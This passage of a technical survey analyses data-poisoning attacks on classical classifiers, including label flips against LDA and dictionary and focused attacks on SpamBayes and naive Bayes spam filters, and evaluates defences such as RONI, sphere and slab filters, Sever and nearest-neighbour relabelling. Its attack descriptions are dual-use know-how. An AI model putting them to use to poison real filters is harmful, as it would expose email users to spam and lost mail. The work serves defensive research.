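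The same poison affects quadratic discriminant analysis quite differently because the method estimates a separate variance for each class. The first class's curve becomes very wide and flat, centred at 2, while the second class's curve stays narrow and centred at 4. The classifier therefore assigns everything between 1.9 and 6.1 to the second class.

| Classifier | Region assigned to the second class | Error, first class | Error, second class |
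|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, clean data | above 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| LDA, poisoned, priors fixed at one half | above 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| LDA, poisoned, priors from counts | above about 4 | under 0.1% | about 50% |
| Quadratic, poisoned, priors fixed at one half | 1.9 to 6.1 | 2.8% | 3.5% |

With one feature, Gaussian naive Bayes with a separate variance for each class gives the same result as the quadratic classifier. The comparison covers only this placement of the poison, which suits an attack on LDA. An attacker targeting a classifier with separate variances would have reason to place the poison elsewhere.

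### Random label flips in LDA

When an attacker flips labels, the poisoned examples in each class are genuine examples of the other class. If the flips are random, we can calculate LDA's boundary exactly for large training sets. Let the true classes be Gaussian with means m₁ and m₂ and a common covariance matrix S, and write d = m₂ − m₁. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the examples labelled class 1, and b the share among those labelled class 2, with a + b < 1.

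Each labelled mean is a weighted average, as before. The mean of labelled class 1 is m₁ + ad, and that of labelled class 2 is m₂ − bd. Their difference is

(1 − a − b)d

so the means move towards each other along the line that joins them.

The covariance of a labelled class also follows the mixture rule. Both parts have covariance S, and their centres differ by d, so labelled class 1 has covariance S + a(1 − a)ddᵀ and labelled class 2 has S + b(1 − b)ddᵀ. Here ddᵀ is the outer product of d with itself, a matrix that adds variance only in the direction of d. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the two labels in the training set, the pooled covariance is

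S + k × ddᵀ, where k = q₁a(1 − a) + q₂b(1 − b)

LDA multiplies the inverse of the pooled covariance by the difference in means to get its feature weights, and these weights fix the boundary's direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of an outer product. Applied here, it yields

(S + k × ddᵀ)⁻¹ d = S⁻¹d / (1 + kD²)

where D² = dᵀS⁻¹d is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the true classes. The poisoned weights are therefore the clean weights S⁻¹d multiplied by

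F = (1 − a − b) / (1 + kD²)

F is between 0 and 1 whenever the flips leave a + b between 0 and 1. All the weights then shrink by this same factor, so the boundary can shift but stays parallel to the clean one. If a + b exceeded 1, F would be negative and every weight would have the wrong sign.

In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) prove the result by the same steps when both classes have the same flip rate ρ, below one half. Substituting their values for a and b into the formulas above gives exactly their mean difference and covariance term. The algebra requires only that the mislabelled examples from each class are a random sample of that class, so it also works when the classes have different flip rates.

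The boundary can move for two reasons. The midpoint between the fitted means shifts by (a − b)/2 times d, and the log prior ratio log(q₂/q₁) has more influence because the weights have shrunk. If the classes are equally common and have the same flip rate, then a = b and q₁ = q₂, and the boundary does not move. Cannings and colleagues report that Lachenbruch, the first to study label noise, showed in 1966 that LDA is robust in this case. They add that this case is an exception. With unequal classes and a given flip rate, LDA reaches the best possible error rate for only one value of D, at which the two shifts cancel.

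In one of their examples, class 1 makes up 90 per cent of the data and class 2 makes up 10 per cent. The two features have unit variance, and the class means are at −1 and +1 on the first feature. Each label flips with probability 0.3. Only 4.5 per cent of the examples labelled as class 1 are wrong, against 79 per cent of those labelled as class 2, because class 1 is so much larger that its flipped examples far outnumber the correctly labelled examples of class 2.

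These shares give an F of 0.12. The flipped labels make the rare class appear to be 34 per cent of the data, which reduces the log prior ratio in favour of the common class from 2.20 to 0.66. But the weights have shrunk to an eighth of their correct size, so the smaller prior term pushes the boundary further than the correct one did. The midpoint moves the other way, but not far enough to compensate, so the boundary ends up at 2.02 on the first feature instead of 1.10. By the formula of Cannings and colleagues, overall error rises only from 7.0 to 8.6 per cent, but LDA now misses 84 per cent of the rare class, up from 54 per cent. At this flip rate and these class sizes, the shifts would cancel only if the means were 8.6 standard deviations apart, and at that distance almost any boundary between them works.

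Even when flipped labels leave the boundary unchanged, they shrink the scores, so LDA makes the right decisions with far too little confidence. With equal classes, the same means as before and 30 per cent of labels flipped, F is 0.22, so a point that should score 5 scores about 1.1.

### Flips that the attacker chooses

The derivation relied on random flipping only when it assumed that the flipped examples have the mean and covariance of their original class. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can choose examples on one side of their class. The labelled means then move off the line through m₁ and m₂, the covariance gains terms in other directions, and the boundary can rotate.

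For example, suppose the two classes have 1,000 examples each, means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and unit variance in both features. The second feature carries no information about the class. The attacker takes the 100 examples of class 2 with the highest values on the second feature and relabels them as class 1. On average, these examples are 1.75 standard deviations above the class 2 mean on that feature. The examples labelled class 1 now have a slightly higher mean on the second feature than those labelled class 2, so LDA treats a high value as evidence for class 1. The boundary tilts by about 26 degrees. With priors taken from the labels, the average error over the two classes rises from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent. Flipping 100 random labels in class 2 would have raised it to 2.7 per cent without tilting the boundary.

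*Linear discriminant analysis with misallocation in training samples* derives the means and covariances of the mixed classes under a general model of mislabelling, and calculates error rates for random mislabelling and two non-random kinds.

Cannings and colleagues also give a condition for flips whose probability depends on the input as well as on the true class. The best possible classifier for the noisy labels agrees with the best one for the true labels if, at almost every input, the class that was more common before the flips is still more common after them. Random flips at a single rate below one half always meet this condition, but LDA can still put the boundary in the wrong place because it fits one Gaussian to each mixed class. Chosen flips can break the condition. In the example, the attacker changed 5 per cent of all the labels, but these included every class 2 label above his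 cut-off on the second feature, so every point in that region is now labelled class 1.

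## Measured damage and the comparison with discriminative classifiers

In experiments on real email, the number of attack emails needed for serious damage has varied by a factor of about 200. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter useless with 101 attack emails, while Miller and colleagues needed more than 20,000 to do rapid damage to plain naive Bayes. The main reason for the gap is the number of different words in each attack email. The source of the mail does not explain it, because both groups used the 2005 spam corpus of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which has 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate messages and builds on email from the energy company Enron.

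### The attacks on SpamBayes

SpamBayes is a close relative of naive Bayes. It splits the header and body of an email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a raw spam score:

score = share of spam emails with the token / (share of spam emails with it + share of legitimate emails with it)

If the two classes were equally common, a token's raw score would be the probability, by Bayes' rule, that an email containing the token is spam. SpamBayes then smooths the raw score by averaging it with a default value, giving the raw score more weight when more training emails contain the token.

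SpamBayes combines token scores by Fisher's method, a procedure for combining independent significance tests, instead of adding log ratios and a prior as naive Bayes does. It ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses at most 150 of the most extreme ones. The filter labels an email legitimate if the combined score, which lies between 0 and 1, is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues regard a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as one marked spam, since the user has to go looking for it.

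The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was tested with a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. One version of the attack email contained the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, and another contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. With 101 of the Usenet emails in the training set (1 per cent of the whole set and 2 per cent of the spam class), SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail. In a simulation of the ideal attack, with every possible word in each attack email, the filter soon marked all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how it classified spam.

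The focused attack targets one legitimate email that the victim has not yet received. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 such emails at random and attacked each one separately, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They assumed the attacker could guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words and sent 300 attack emails, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16 per cent of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent.) When the attacker guessed half the words and sent only 100 emails, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

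The attack can succeed even if the attacker misses 70 per cent of the words because, as in naive Bayes, including a word in the attack emails raises its score far more than leaving it out lowers it. For example, a word that appears in 50 of the 2,500 legitimate emails and 5 of the 2,500 spam emails has a raw score of 0.09. If all 300 attack emails contain the word, its score rises to 0.84. If none do, the larger spam class lowers the score to 0.08. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the token scores of three target emails before and after the attack.

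### Plain naive Bayes and attack emails of ordinary length

Miller and colleagues used plain naive Bayes on word counts as the baseline for a defence. They gave their attack emails the lengths of genuine spam and filled them with words drawn at random from the filter's model of legitimate mail. They measured accuracy on 2,000 legitimate and 1,994 spam emails. Accuracy fell rapidly only once the number of attack emails passed 20,000, when they made up 71 per cent of the spam class. It fell faster when the attacker used only words more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

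The limit on word evidence from the previous section helps to explain why the filter kept working for so long. With 20,000 attack emails, each occurrence of a word can still contribute as much as log(1/0.71) = 0.34 in favour of legitimate mail. If the priors come from the training counts, the prior term is −1.25, so four occurrences of strongly legitimate words can cancel it, ignoring any evidence for spam. After the largest attack, cancelling the prior term took 34 such occurrences.

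| | Nelson and colleagues, dictionary attack | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | SpamBayes | Naive Bayes on word counts |
| Genuine training emails | 10,000 | 15,977 |
| Attack emails at which the damage became serious | 101 | more than 20,000 |
| Attacker's share of the spam class | 2% | more than 71% |
| Words in one attack email | about 90,000 or more | as many as in a genuine spam email |
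| Measure of damage | legitimate mail misclassified | accuracy over both classes |

SpamBayes counts a token at most once per email, so the dictionary emails did their damage because each could cover almost the whole vocabulary, not because they contained so much text. With 101 attack emails, a word on the attacker's list gains 101 appearances in spam. In the other study, an attack email contains a given word about as often as a legitimate email does. If the word appears in 0.5 per cent of legitimate emails, the attacker needs about 20,000 attack emails to add 101 appearances. This conversion is rough because the two filters turn counts into scores differently, but it accounts for a gap of the right size.

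The measures also make the SpamBayes result look worse. On a test set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails, misclassifying 36 per cent of the legitimate mail would lower overall accuracy by only 18 points if the filter handled spam as before. A filter that labelled every message spam would still be 50 per cent accurate, but someone who relies on email would find a filter useless well before its accuracy fell that far.

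### Generative and discriminative classifiers under random noise

Neither study ran a discriminative classifier on the same poisoned mail. Experiments that compare the two families on the same data tend to use random errors, and they do not support a general claim that either family is more robust.

Random label noise is unusually easy to withstand in principle when every label has the same chance, below one half, of being flipped. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey chapter, explains that such noise preserves the expected ranking of the candidate classifiers, so given enough data, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels. The chapter contrasts this with malicious noise, in which an adversary may change the inputs as well as the labels.

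Common classifiers do not get the full benefit, because they do not simply minimise the number of training mistakes. LDA fits Gaussians, and a support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, which penalises an example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. According to *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Manwani and Sastry proved that even uniform label noise can make the hinge loss choose a worse rule. Neither generative nor discriminative classifiers therefore have a theoretical guarantee.

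*A study of the effect of different types of noise* (Nettleton, Orriols Puig and Fornells, 2010) is often relevant to claims that naive Bayes is robust. It tested Gaussian naive Bayes, a decision tree (C4.5), a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear support vector machine on 13 two-class datasets of 150 to 768 examples each, derived from seven problems. For label noise, the researchers flipped labels at random in the larger class only. The table gives average accuracy on clean test data.

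| Classifier | Clean labels | 10% of the larger class flipped | 50% of the larger class flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.1% | 86.9% | 68.2% |
| Decision tree | 89.3% | 89.1% | 54.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.8% | 86.2% | 60.5% |
| Support vector machine | 87.2% | 86.6% | 39.4% |

At 10 per cent noise, naive Bayes lost 3.2 points, while the support vector machine lost 0.6 and the tree 0.2. The differences in rank between the four methods were not statistically significant. At 50 per cent noise, the differences in rank were significant, and naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy by a wide margin.

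The 50 per cent test is strange, however. Flipping half the labels of the larger class halves the chance that an input carries that class's label, so that chance can never exceed 50 per cent. A classifier that learned the noisy labels perfectly would therefore assign every input to the smaller class and average 30 per cent accuracy over these 13 datasets. The support vector machine came fairly close to that.

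Naive Bayes probably did better because it fits such labels badly. Labels flip only from the larger class to the smaller, so the examples still labelled as the larger class are a clean random sample of it, and its fitted distribution hardly changes. The smaller class receives the mislabelled examples, which make its fitted distribution wide and flat. Near the centre of the larger class, that class's narrower curve can therefore still be higher. Suppose the classes are Gaussians with means 0 and 4 and unit variance, and the class at 0 is twice as large. After half of the larger class's labels flip, Gaussian naive Bayes still classifies 82 per cent of inputs correctly, against 33 per cent for a classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly. This advantage comes from fitting each class separately, but it depends on one-way flips and on classes of a convenient shape.

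Nettleton and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes was in general the most robust of the four classifiers. They base this on 11 set-ups, of which eight had noise in the features and only two had wrong labels. Naive Bayes held up well against noisy features. When the experimenters replaced half the values of each feature in the training data with random ones, its accuracy fell by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the support vector machine, 3.0 for the decision tree and 8.5 for nearest neighbour.

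More recent work on LDA appears to favour discriminative methods. *TabPFN* (2025) compares LDA with nearest neighbours and with the TabPFN model, a neural network trained on synthetic tables of data to predict labels directly. One test, taken from Cannings and colleagues, uses two Gaussian classes whose means are three standard deviations apart, with 90 per cent of the data in one class. The paper reports that LDA showed no robustness to label noise in this test. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, TabPFN came close to the best possible classifier once it had at least 5,000 training examples.

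"No robustness" overstates the harm to overall error. By the formulas in the previous section, LDA's error rises from 3.4 to 4.4 per cent when 30 per cent of labels are flipped and data are unlimited. The rare class is affected most, as in the earlier example, with LDA missing 42 per cent of it instead of 22 per cent.

The result also provides little evidence about generative classifiers as a family. At this noise level, the probability of either noisy label always lies between 30 and 70 per cent, however clear the input. LDA cannot represent this, because its log-odds are linear in the features, so its probabilities approach 0 and 1. Logistic regression has the same linear form, so it has the same problem. TabPFN can fit a more flexible curve. The comparison is therefore between a rigid model and a flexible one, and a flexible generative model might do as well as TabPFN.

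In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) used ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware files into seven families, flipping between 10 and 100 per cent of the training labels at random. The support vector machine's accuracy, about 96 per cent on clean labels, hardly changed until more than 60 per cent of labels had been flipped, while the random forest's fell almost steadily. Gaussian naive Bayes, the generative classifier in the experiment, did very poorly even on clean data, so its results provide little evidence about robustness. Bhargava and Stamp attribute its poor performance to features that are not independent within each class.

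The support vector machine's tolerance of random label flips is also less surprising than it sounds. If the flips spread wrong labels evenly across the other six families, the true family remains the most common label for its own files until about 86 per cent of labels are wrong. Although the paper's title calls this an attack, an attacker who can choose labels has no reason to spread them evenly.

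Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, corrupted the inputs instead of the labels. The classifiers had to identify which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from. Karr and Ruane compared a Bayes classifier, built on the frequencies of three-letter sequences, with a small neural network, a decision tree and a random forest. On clean training data the Bayes classifier got 80 per cent right and the forest 86 per cent. As a growing share of the letters was changed at random, all four classifiers lost accuracy at essentially the same rate and collapsed when the share reached about 75 per cent. DNA has four letters, so if each replacement is equally likely, a sequence with 75 per cent of its letters replaced is pure noise. Karr and Ruane also ran a test with wrong labels, but describe results only for the three discriminative models.

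Some new studies do not test generative classifiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, randomly flips 5, 10 and 20 per cent of labels and tests logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest.

### Patterned errors and chosen poison

Labelling errors that follow a pattern do more harm than the same number of random errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured this on a task with twelve topics and 2,818 training examples, using a classifier based on weighted word counts. In the random condition, a mislabelled example could be given any of the other topics. In the patterned condition, it was given the topic that models trained on clean data most often confused with the correct one, so mislabelled questions about logging in were all labelled as questions about passwords.

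With 20 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy fell by 6.9 points under random errors and 10.1 under patterned ones. At 40 per cent, the losses were 19.5 and 35.1 points. Even then, 60 per cent of each topic's labels were correct, so the true topic remained the most common label. These patterned errors imitate honest mistakes, and an attacker who studied the classifier could presumably cause larger losses.

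Evidence on attacker-chosen poison tends to come from separate studies of each classifier family. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) examines worst-case label flips for support vector machines, while Nelson and colleagues and Miller and colleagues attacked Bayesian filters. Comparing their numbers would not show which family is more robust, for the same reasons that the two spam studies' results differ by a factor of two hundred.

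A small example shows how much the ranking depends on where the attacker puts the poison. It uses the two Gaussian classes from earlier, with means 0 and 4, unit variance and 1,000 genuine examples each. The attacker adds 53 examples labelled as the first class, which make up 5 per cent of that class, and places them all at one point. LDA takes its priors from the training counts, and logistic regression has no penalty on large weights. The table shows each method's boundary and how many genuine members of each class it misclassifies.

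| Position of the poison | LDA boundary | LDA errors, first / second class | Logistic regression boundary | Logistic regression errors, first / second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.0 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| −40 | 1.3 | 9.0% / 0.4% | 2.0 | 2.3% / 2.3% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7% / 3.0% | 2.3 | 1.2% / 4.1% |
| 40 | 4.0 | under 0.1% / about 50% | 3.5 | under 0.1% / 31% |

Poison at −40 hurts only LDA. The points lie far out on the first class's side, so their labels look correct. LDA still averages them in, which lowers the first class's mean to −2 and inflates the shared variance. Logistic regression barely changes, because it adjusts its weights according to the gap between each label and the predicted probability, which is practically zero for these points. A support vector machine's boundary would not move either, because the hinge loss is zero for points well on the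 correct side.

When the poisoned points are at 4, in the middle of the second class, the order reverses and logistic regression is damaged slightly more than LDA. LDA's estimate of the first class's mean hardly moves, but the 53 points are confident mistakes for logistic regression, and accommodating them more than halves its weight on the feature.

Poison at 40 ruins both LDA and logistic regression. With a single feature, logistic regression's learned weight has the same sign as the difference between the two labelled means, so poison beyond about 80 reverses the direction of both classifiers.

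In this example, an attacker who can only add correctly labelled training points would therefore do better against LDA than against logistic regression. An attacker who can also get points mislabelled can attack either classifier effectively.

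## Filtering training data with the help of trusted examples

Data sanitisation means finding suspect training examples and removing or relabelling them before fitting the model. It is easier with a trusted set, a collection of labelled examples known to be free of poisoning. The defender can use this set to measure how much training on an email harms accuracy, learn what normal members of each class look like, and tune a filter's settings.

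### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues, whose dictionary attack disabled SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It tests each candidate email by training with and without it:

1. Draw a training set of 20 emails and a validation set of 50 from the mail already collected.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
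3. Count the mistakes that each filter makes on the 50 validation emails.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if it adds more mistakes than a set threshold.

The effect of a single email is easy to see in the tiny training set. For example, if none of its ten spam emails contains the word "meeting", adding one attack email that does raises the log of the word's estimated share in spam by 0.61 under naive Bayes with add-one smoothing. In a training set with 5,000 spam emails, 100 of which contain the word, the same attack email raises it by only 0.01.

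Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. About 25 of the 50 validation emails were legitimate. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam email. A threshold between these two numbers caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

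The researchers call these experiments preliminary. Although there were no false alarms in 120 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, which would mean rejecting 125 of 5,000 genuine spam emails. The dictionary emails were also easy to detect because of their huge vocabulary. The shorter attack emails of Miller and colleagues would each affect far fewer words and would probably be harder to detect.

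RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The attack emails lower accuracy on the validation set only if it contains mail similar to the targeted email. If the target belongs to a type that makes up 1 per cent of legitimate mail, a validation set with 25 legitimate emails has a 78 per cent chance of containing none of that type. With 300 legitimate emails the chance falls to 5 per cent, but one or two mistakes among 300 would still be hard to notice.

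The emails in step 1 need to be clean. If 1 per cent of the pool is poison, a draw of 70 emails has an even chance of containing at least one attack email. That email can hide the effect of the next attack email. For example, suppose a word appears in one of ten legitimate emails and in none of ten spam emails, so its raw SpamBayes score is 0. The first dictionary email raises the score to 0.48, but a second raises it only to 0.63.

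### Resetting the cut-offs

Nelson and colleagues' second defence keeps the poisoned emails in the training data but changes the score thresholds SpamBayes uses to label a message legitimate, unsure or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If it raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and new thresholds would undo the damage.

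This dynamic threshold defence splits the training set in half, trains the filter on one half and scores the other. For any possible cut-off t, it then calculates

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

The cut-off between "legitimate" and "unsure" goes where g is 0.05, and the one between "unsure" and "spam" goes where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90. Neither version needs a trusted set, but the half of the data used for scoring may contain poison.

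In the experiment, the attacker controlled up to 10 per cent of the training messages. The filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled just 1 per cent of the messages, so users would have to sort most of their spam by hand.

One possible reason comes from the formula. At g = 0.95, the upper cut-off must have 19 spam emails below it for every legitimate email above it. In a validation half with 2,500 emails of each class, about 130 legitimate emails with high scores are enough to push the cut-off above nearly all the spam.

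A dictionary attack shifts the scores and also narrows the gap between legitimate email and spam, which a new cut-off cannot restore. Suppose ten attack emails containing all three words enter the spam class of the small naive Bayes filter from earlier. Counting only words present, the score of an email with "meeting" and "agenda" falls from +5.99 to +2.50, while that of an email with only "prize" falls from −2.71 to −3.00. The gap shrinks from 8.7 to 5.5 because "meeting" and "agenda" were rarer in spam than "prize" before the attack.

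### Distance from the class centre

Many filters work without retraining. They measure how far each example lies from the centre of its labelled class, which is the average of that class's inputs, and remove those that are too far away. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analyse two rules of this kind. If m is the centre of the example's labelled class and m′ the centre of the other class, the rules keep an example x only if

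- sphere: ‖x − m‖ ≤ r
- slab: |(x − m) · (m − m′)| ≤ s

The sphere rule limits how far a point can be from its class centre in any direction, while the slab rule limits this distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

If the centre is known from trusted data, the sphere directly limits how far poison can move a Gaussian class mean. Every poisoned example that survives filtering lies within r of the true centre. If poison makes up a share ε of the class after filtering, it can therefore shift the mean by at most εr, plus any small shift from removing genuine examples. In the earlier example with means of 0 and 4 and unit variance, poison at 40 made up 5 per cent of the first class and moved the LDA boundary from 2 to 3. With r = 3 and the same share of poison, the attacker does the most damage by placing the points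 at 3. The mean then moves by 0.15 and the boundary by 0.075, and the second class's error is 2.7 per cent instead of 15.9. The filter removes about 0.3 per cent of the genuine examples.

The sphere gives much weaker protection when there are many features. With 10,000 independent features of unit variance, genuine examples lie about 100 from their centre, so r must also be about 100. An attacker can place all the poisoned examples at that distance in the same direction. If they make up five per cent of a class, they can move its mean by 5, which is more than the gap between the classes in the example. The slab rule blocks this move, but an attacker who stays within the sphere can still push the mean sideways and tilt the boundary.

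### A bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues bound the damage for a defender who filters the data and then trains a classifier with a convex loss, such as the hinge loss. Let ε now be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones in the whole training set. For any set of model weights w, define

U(w) = average loss of w on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of w on any example the filter lets through

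Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the remaining data, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other w. The poison adds at most the second term of U(w) to the total for w, so the trained model's total is at most U(w). Because losses are never negative, its loss on the clean examples alone is also at most U(w), wherever the attacker puts the poison. If some w has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter, poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data cannot raise the clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. An algorithm searches for the w with the lowest bound, and the worst points it finds along the way form a candidate attack, which shows how tight the bound is.

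The bound is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove genuine examples that matter. Computing it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for assessing a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee of a deployed system's performance. The bound does not carry over directly to naive Bayes or LDA. Those classifiers maximise likelihood, and limiting the loss of likelihood does not limit the number of classification errors, as limiting the hinge loss does.

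Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres and combined both rules. They trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 1s from 7s (the MNIST-1-7 dataset) and dogs from fish (Dogfish). Even with poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, the upper bounds on error were 7 and 10 per cent, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent. On film reviews from the site IMDB, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the filter had the true centres. The reviews have 89,527 word features, and many are irrelevant. These irrelevant features give the attacker plenty of room to place poison that passes the filter, but they don't help separate the classes.

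### Centres computed from poisoned data

A defender without trusted data has to estimate the centres from the same examples they are trying to filter. At up to 5 per cent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the two image datasets were safe. At 30 per cent, their attack raised the error from 1 to 40 per cent on the handwritten digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. If the attacker puts all this poison in one of two equal classes, it makes up three-eighths of that class and moves the centre three-eighths of the way towards the poison. The line between the centres can also turn, so the slab admits points that the original slab would have excluded.

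A shifted centre can do harm even when the filter removes every poisoned example. In the example with one feature, 5 per cent poison at 40 moves the first class's estimated centre to 2. A filter with a radius of 3 then keeps values from −1 to 5. It discards all the poison but also the 16 per cent of genuine examples below −1, so the mean of the remaining examples is 0.29. With the true centre, the worst poison that could pass the filter would have moved the mean by only 0.15.

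One remedy is to fix the centres before accepting any outside data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies the sphere and slab rules for a classifier that learns from a stream of examples, and takes the centres from a separate initialisation set. It assumes that the attacker knows the rule and its settings but cannot change them.

### Attacks adapted to the filter

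A filter may stop existing attacks only because nobody designed them to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade five filters: the sphere, the slab, and three that flag examples far from their nearest neighbours, poorly fitted by the model, or outside the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter learned what was normal from the poisoned data and removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. The older attacks they tested failed against these filters. The new attacks, with poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, raised a support vector machine's error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron spam and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB reviews.

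Koh and colleagues point out that outlier detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate his examples so that none looks unusual. They also assumed that the attacker knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the attacker was wrong about the classifier's loss function or training algorithm, the filter that removes badly fitted examples reduced the damage considerably. The experiments did not include naive Bayes or LDA, so the error rates are weak evidence about those classifiers. But the filters do not depend on the classifier, so poison that gets past them would also enter a generative classifier's training data.

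A filter that removes a fixed share of each class can leave poisoned examples in the training data even if it detects all of them. Spam makes up about 30 per cent of the 4,137 emails in the Enron training set. If an attacker adds 124 emails and labels them all as spam, they form 9 per cent of the spam class. A filter that removes 5 per cent of each class then leaves at least 55 of them.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better model of normal data would solve the problem. Even if normal data followed a Gaussian distribution that the defender knew exactly, an attacker could choose plausible points that skew the sample's average. They see more promise in estimators with proofs of robustness and in limiting how much any one example can add to the loss, although such a limit makes training harder.

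*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter of the latter kind. It trains the model and calculates each example's gradient, which describes how that example would change the model's parameters. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest along it, and retrains. For the mean m of a Gaussian class with identity covariance, the gradient of an example x is x − m, so the filter finds the direction in which the class is most spread out and removes the most extreme examples along it.

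They tested the filter on the Enron data with the attacks of Koh and colleagues. With 1 per cent poison, the worst error was 7.3 per cent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for the alternatives. With 3 per cent poison, the worst error was 13.5 per cent after two rounds of removal, because some poisoned examples looked harmless until others were removed. A third round reduced the error on the six most damaging attacks to at most 7.4 per cent.

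Sever needs no trusted set, but the defender must choose how many examples to remove and in how many rounds. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) object in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* that a defender cannot know in advance how much to remove. They also note that the reported Sever results include error rates but not the number of genuine examples the filter discarded.

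### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

When an attacker flips labels, the inputs are still genuine, so deleting them wastes data. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, correct the labels instead. For each training example, their method finds the k nearest other examples, usually by Euclidean distance. If the most common label among these neighbours makes up at least a set fraction of them, between 0.5 and 1, the method assigns that label to the example. The defender can repeat the process until no labels change.

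The method works best far from the boundary between the classes, where genuine neighbours nearly all share one label and flipped labels tend to do the most damage. Near the boundary it also relabels some genuine examples, but Paudice and colleagues expect this to affect both classes about equally.

The best choice of k depends on how much of the data is poisoned. If an attacker flips 20 per cent of labels at random, the chance that most neighbours of an example deep inside a class have the wrong label is 5.8 per cent for k = 5 and 1.2 per cent for k = 11. In the experiments, larger values of k worked better against heavy poisoning, and smaller values did slightly better when there was little or none. The results were more sensitive to the threshold than to k. A high threshold left too many flipped labels in place, while a low one slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

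Clustered flips are harder to correct. In the earlier LDA example, the attacker relabelled the 100 members of class 2 with the highest values on the second feature. With k = 5, most of a flipped example's neighbours are also flipped, so the wrong label usually stays. With k = 201, the other 99 flipped examples can no longer form a majority alone, but the method would also relabel a correctly labelled group of 100 unusual examples surrounded by the other class. Li and colleagues make this criticism in general terms and add that tuning k requires clean data.

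Paudice and colleagues chose k on a trusted validation set of 100 examples, the same size as the training set. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, relabelling brought the error back to roughly its level without flipping, but a defender with 100 trusted examples could have trained on those alone. A harder test would combine a small trusted set with a much larger untrusted one.

### Choosing a filter

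Training on the trusted set alone is therefore the first option to try. It suits naive Bayes better than many classifiers, because naive Bayes may need relatively few examples. If a word appears in 2 per cent of spam, an estimate of that share from 100 trusted spam emails has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. In the earlier attack, ten poisoned emails moved such an estimate from 2 to 10.9 per cent, a much larger error. The trusted set's weakness is words that it does not contain, so for those the defender needs the larger set and can use the trusted emails to check it or to supply class centres.

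Correct labels are not enough to make data trusted, because a dictionary attack email correctly labelled as spam would still poison the trusted set. Mail is safer if it was collected before an attacker had any reason to interfere, or if it comes from accounts the attacker cannot reach. Koh and colleagues warn that defences built on trusted data are especially vulnerable if an attacker compromises that data.

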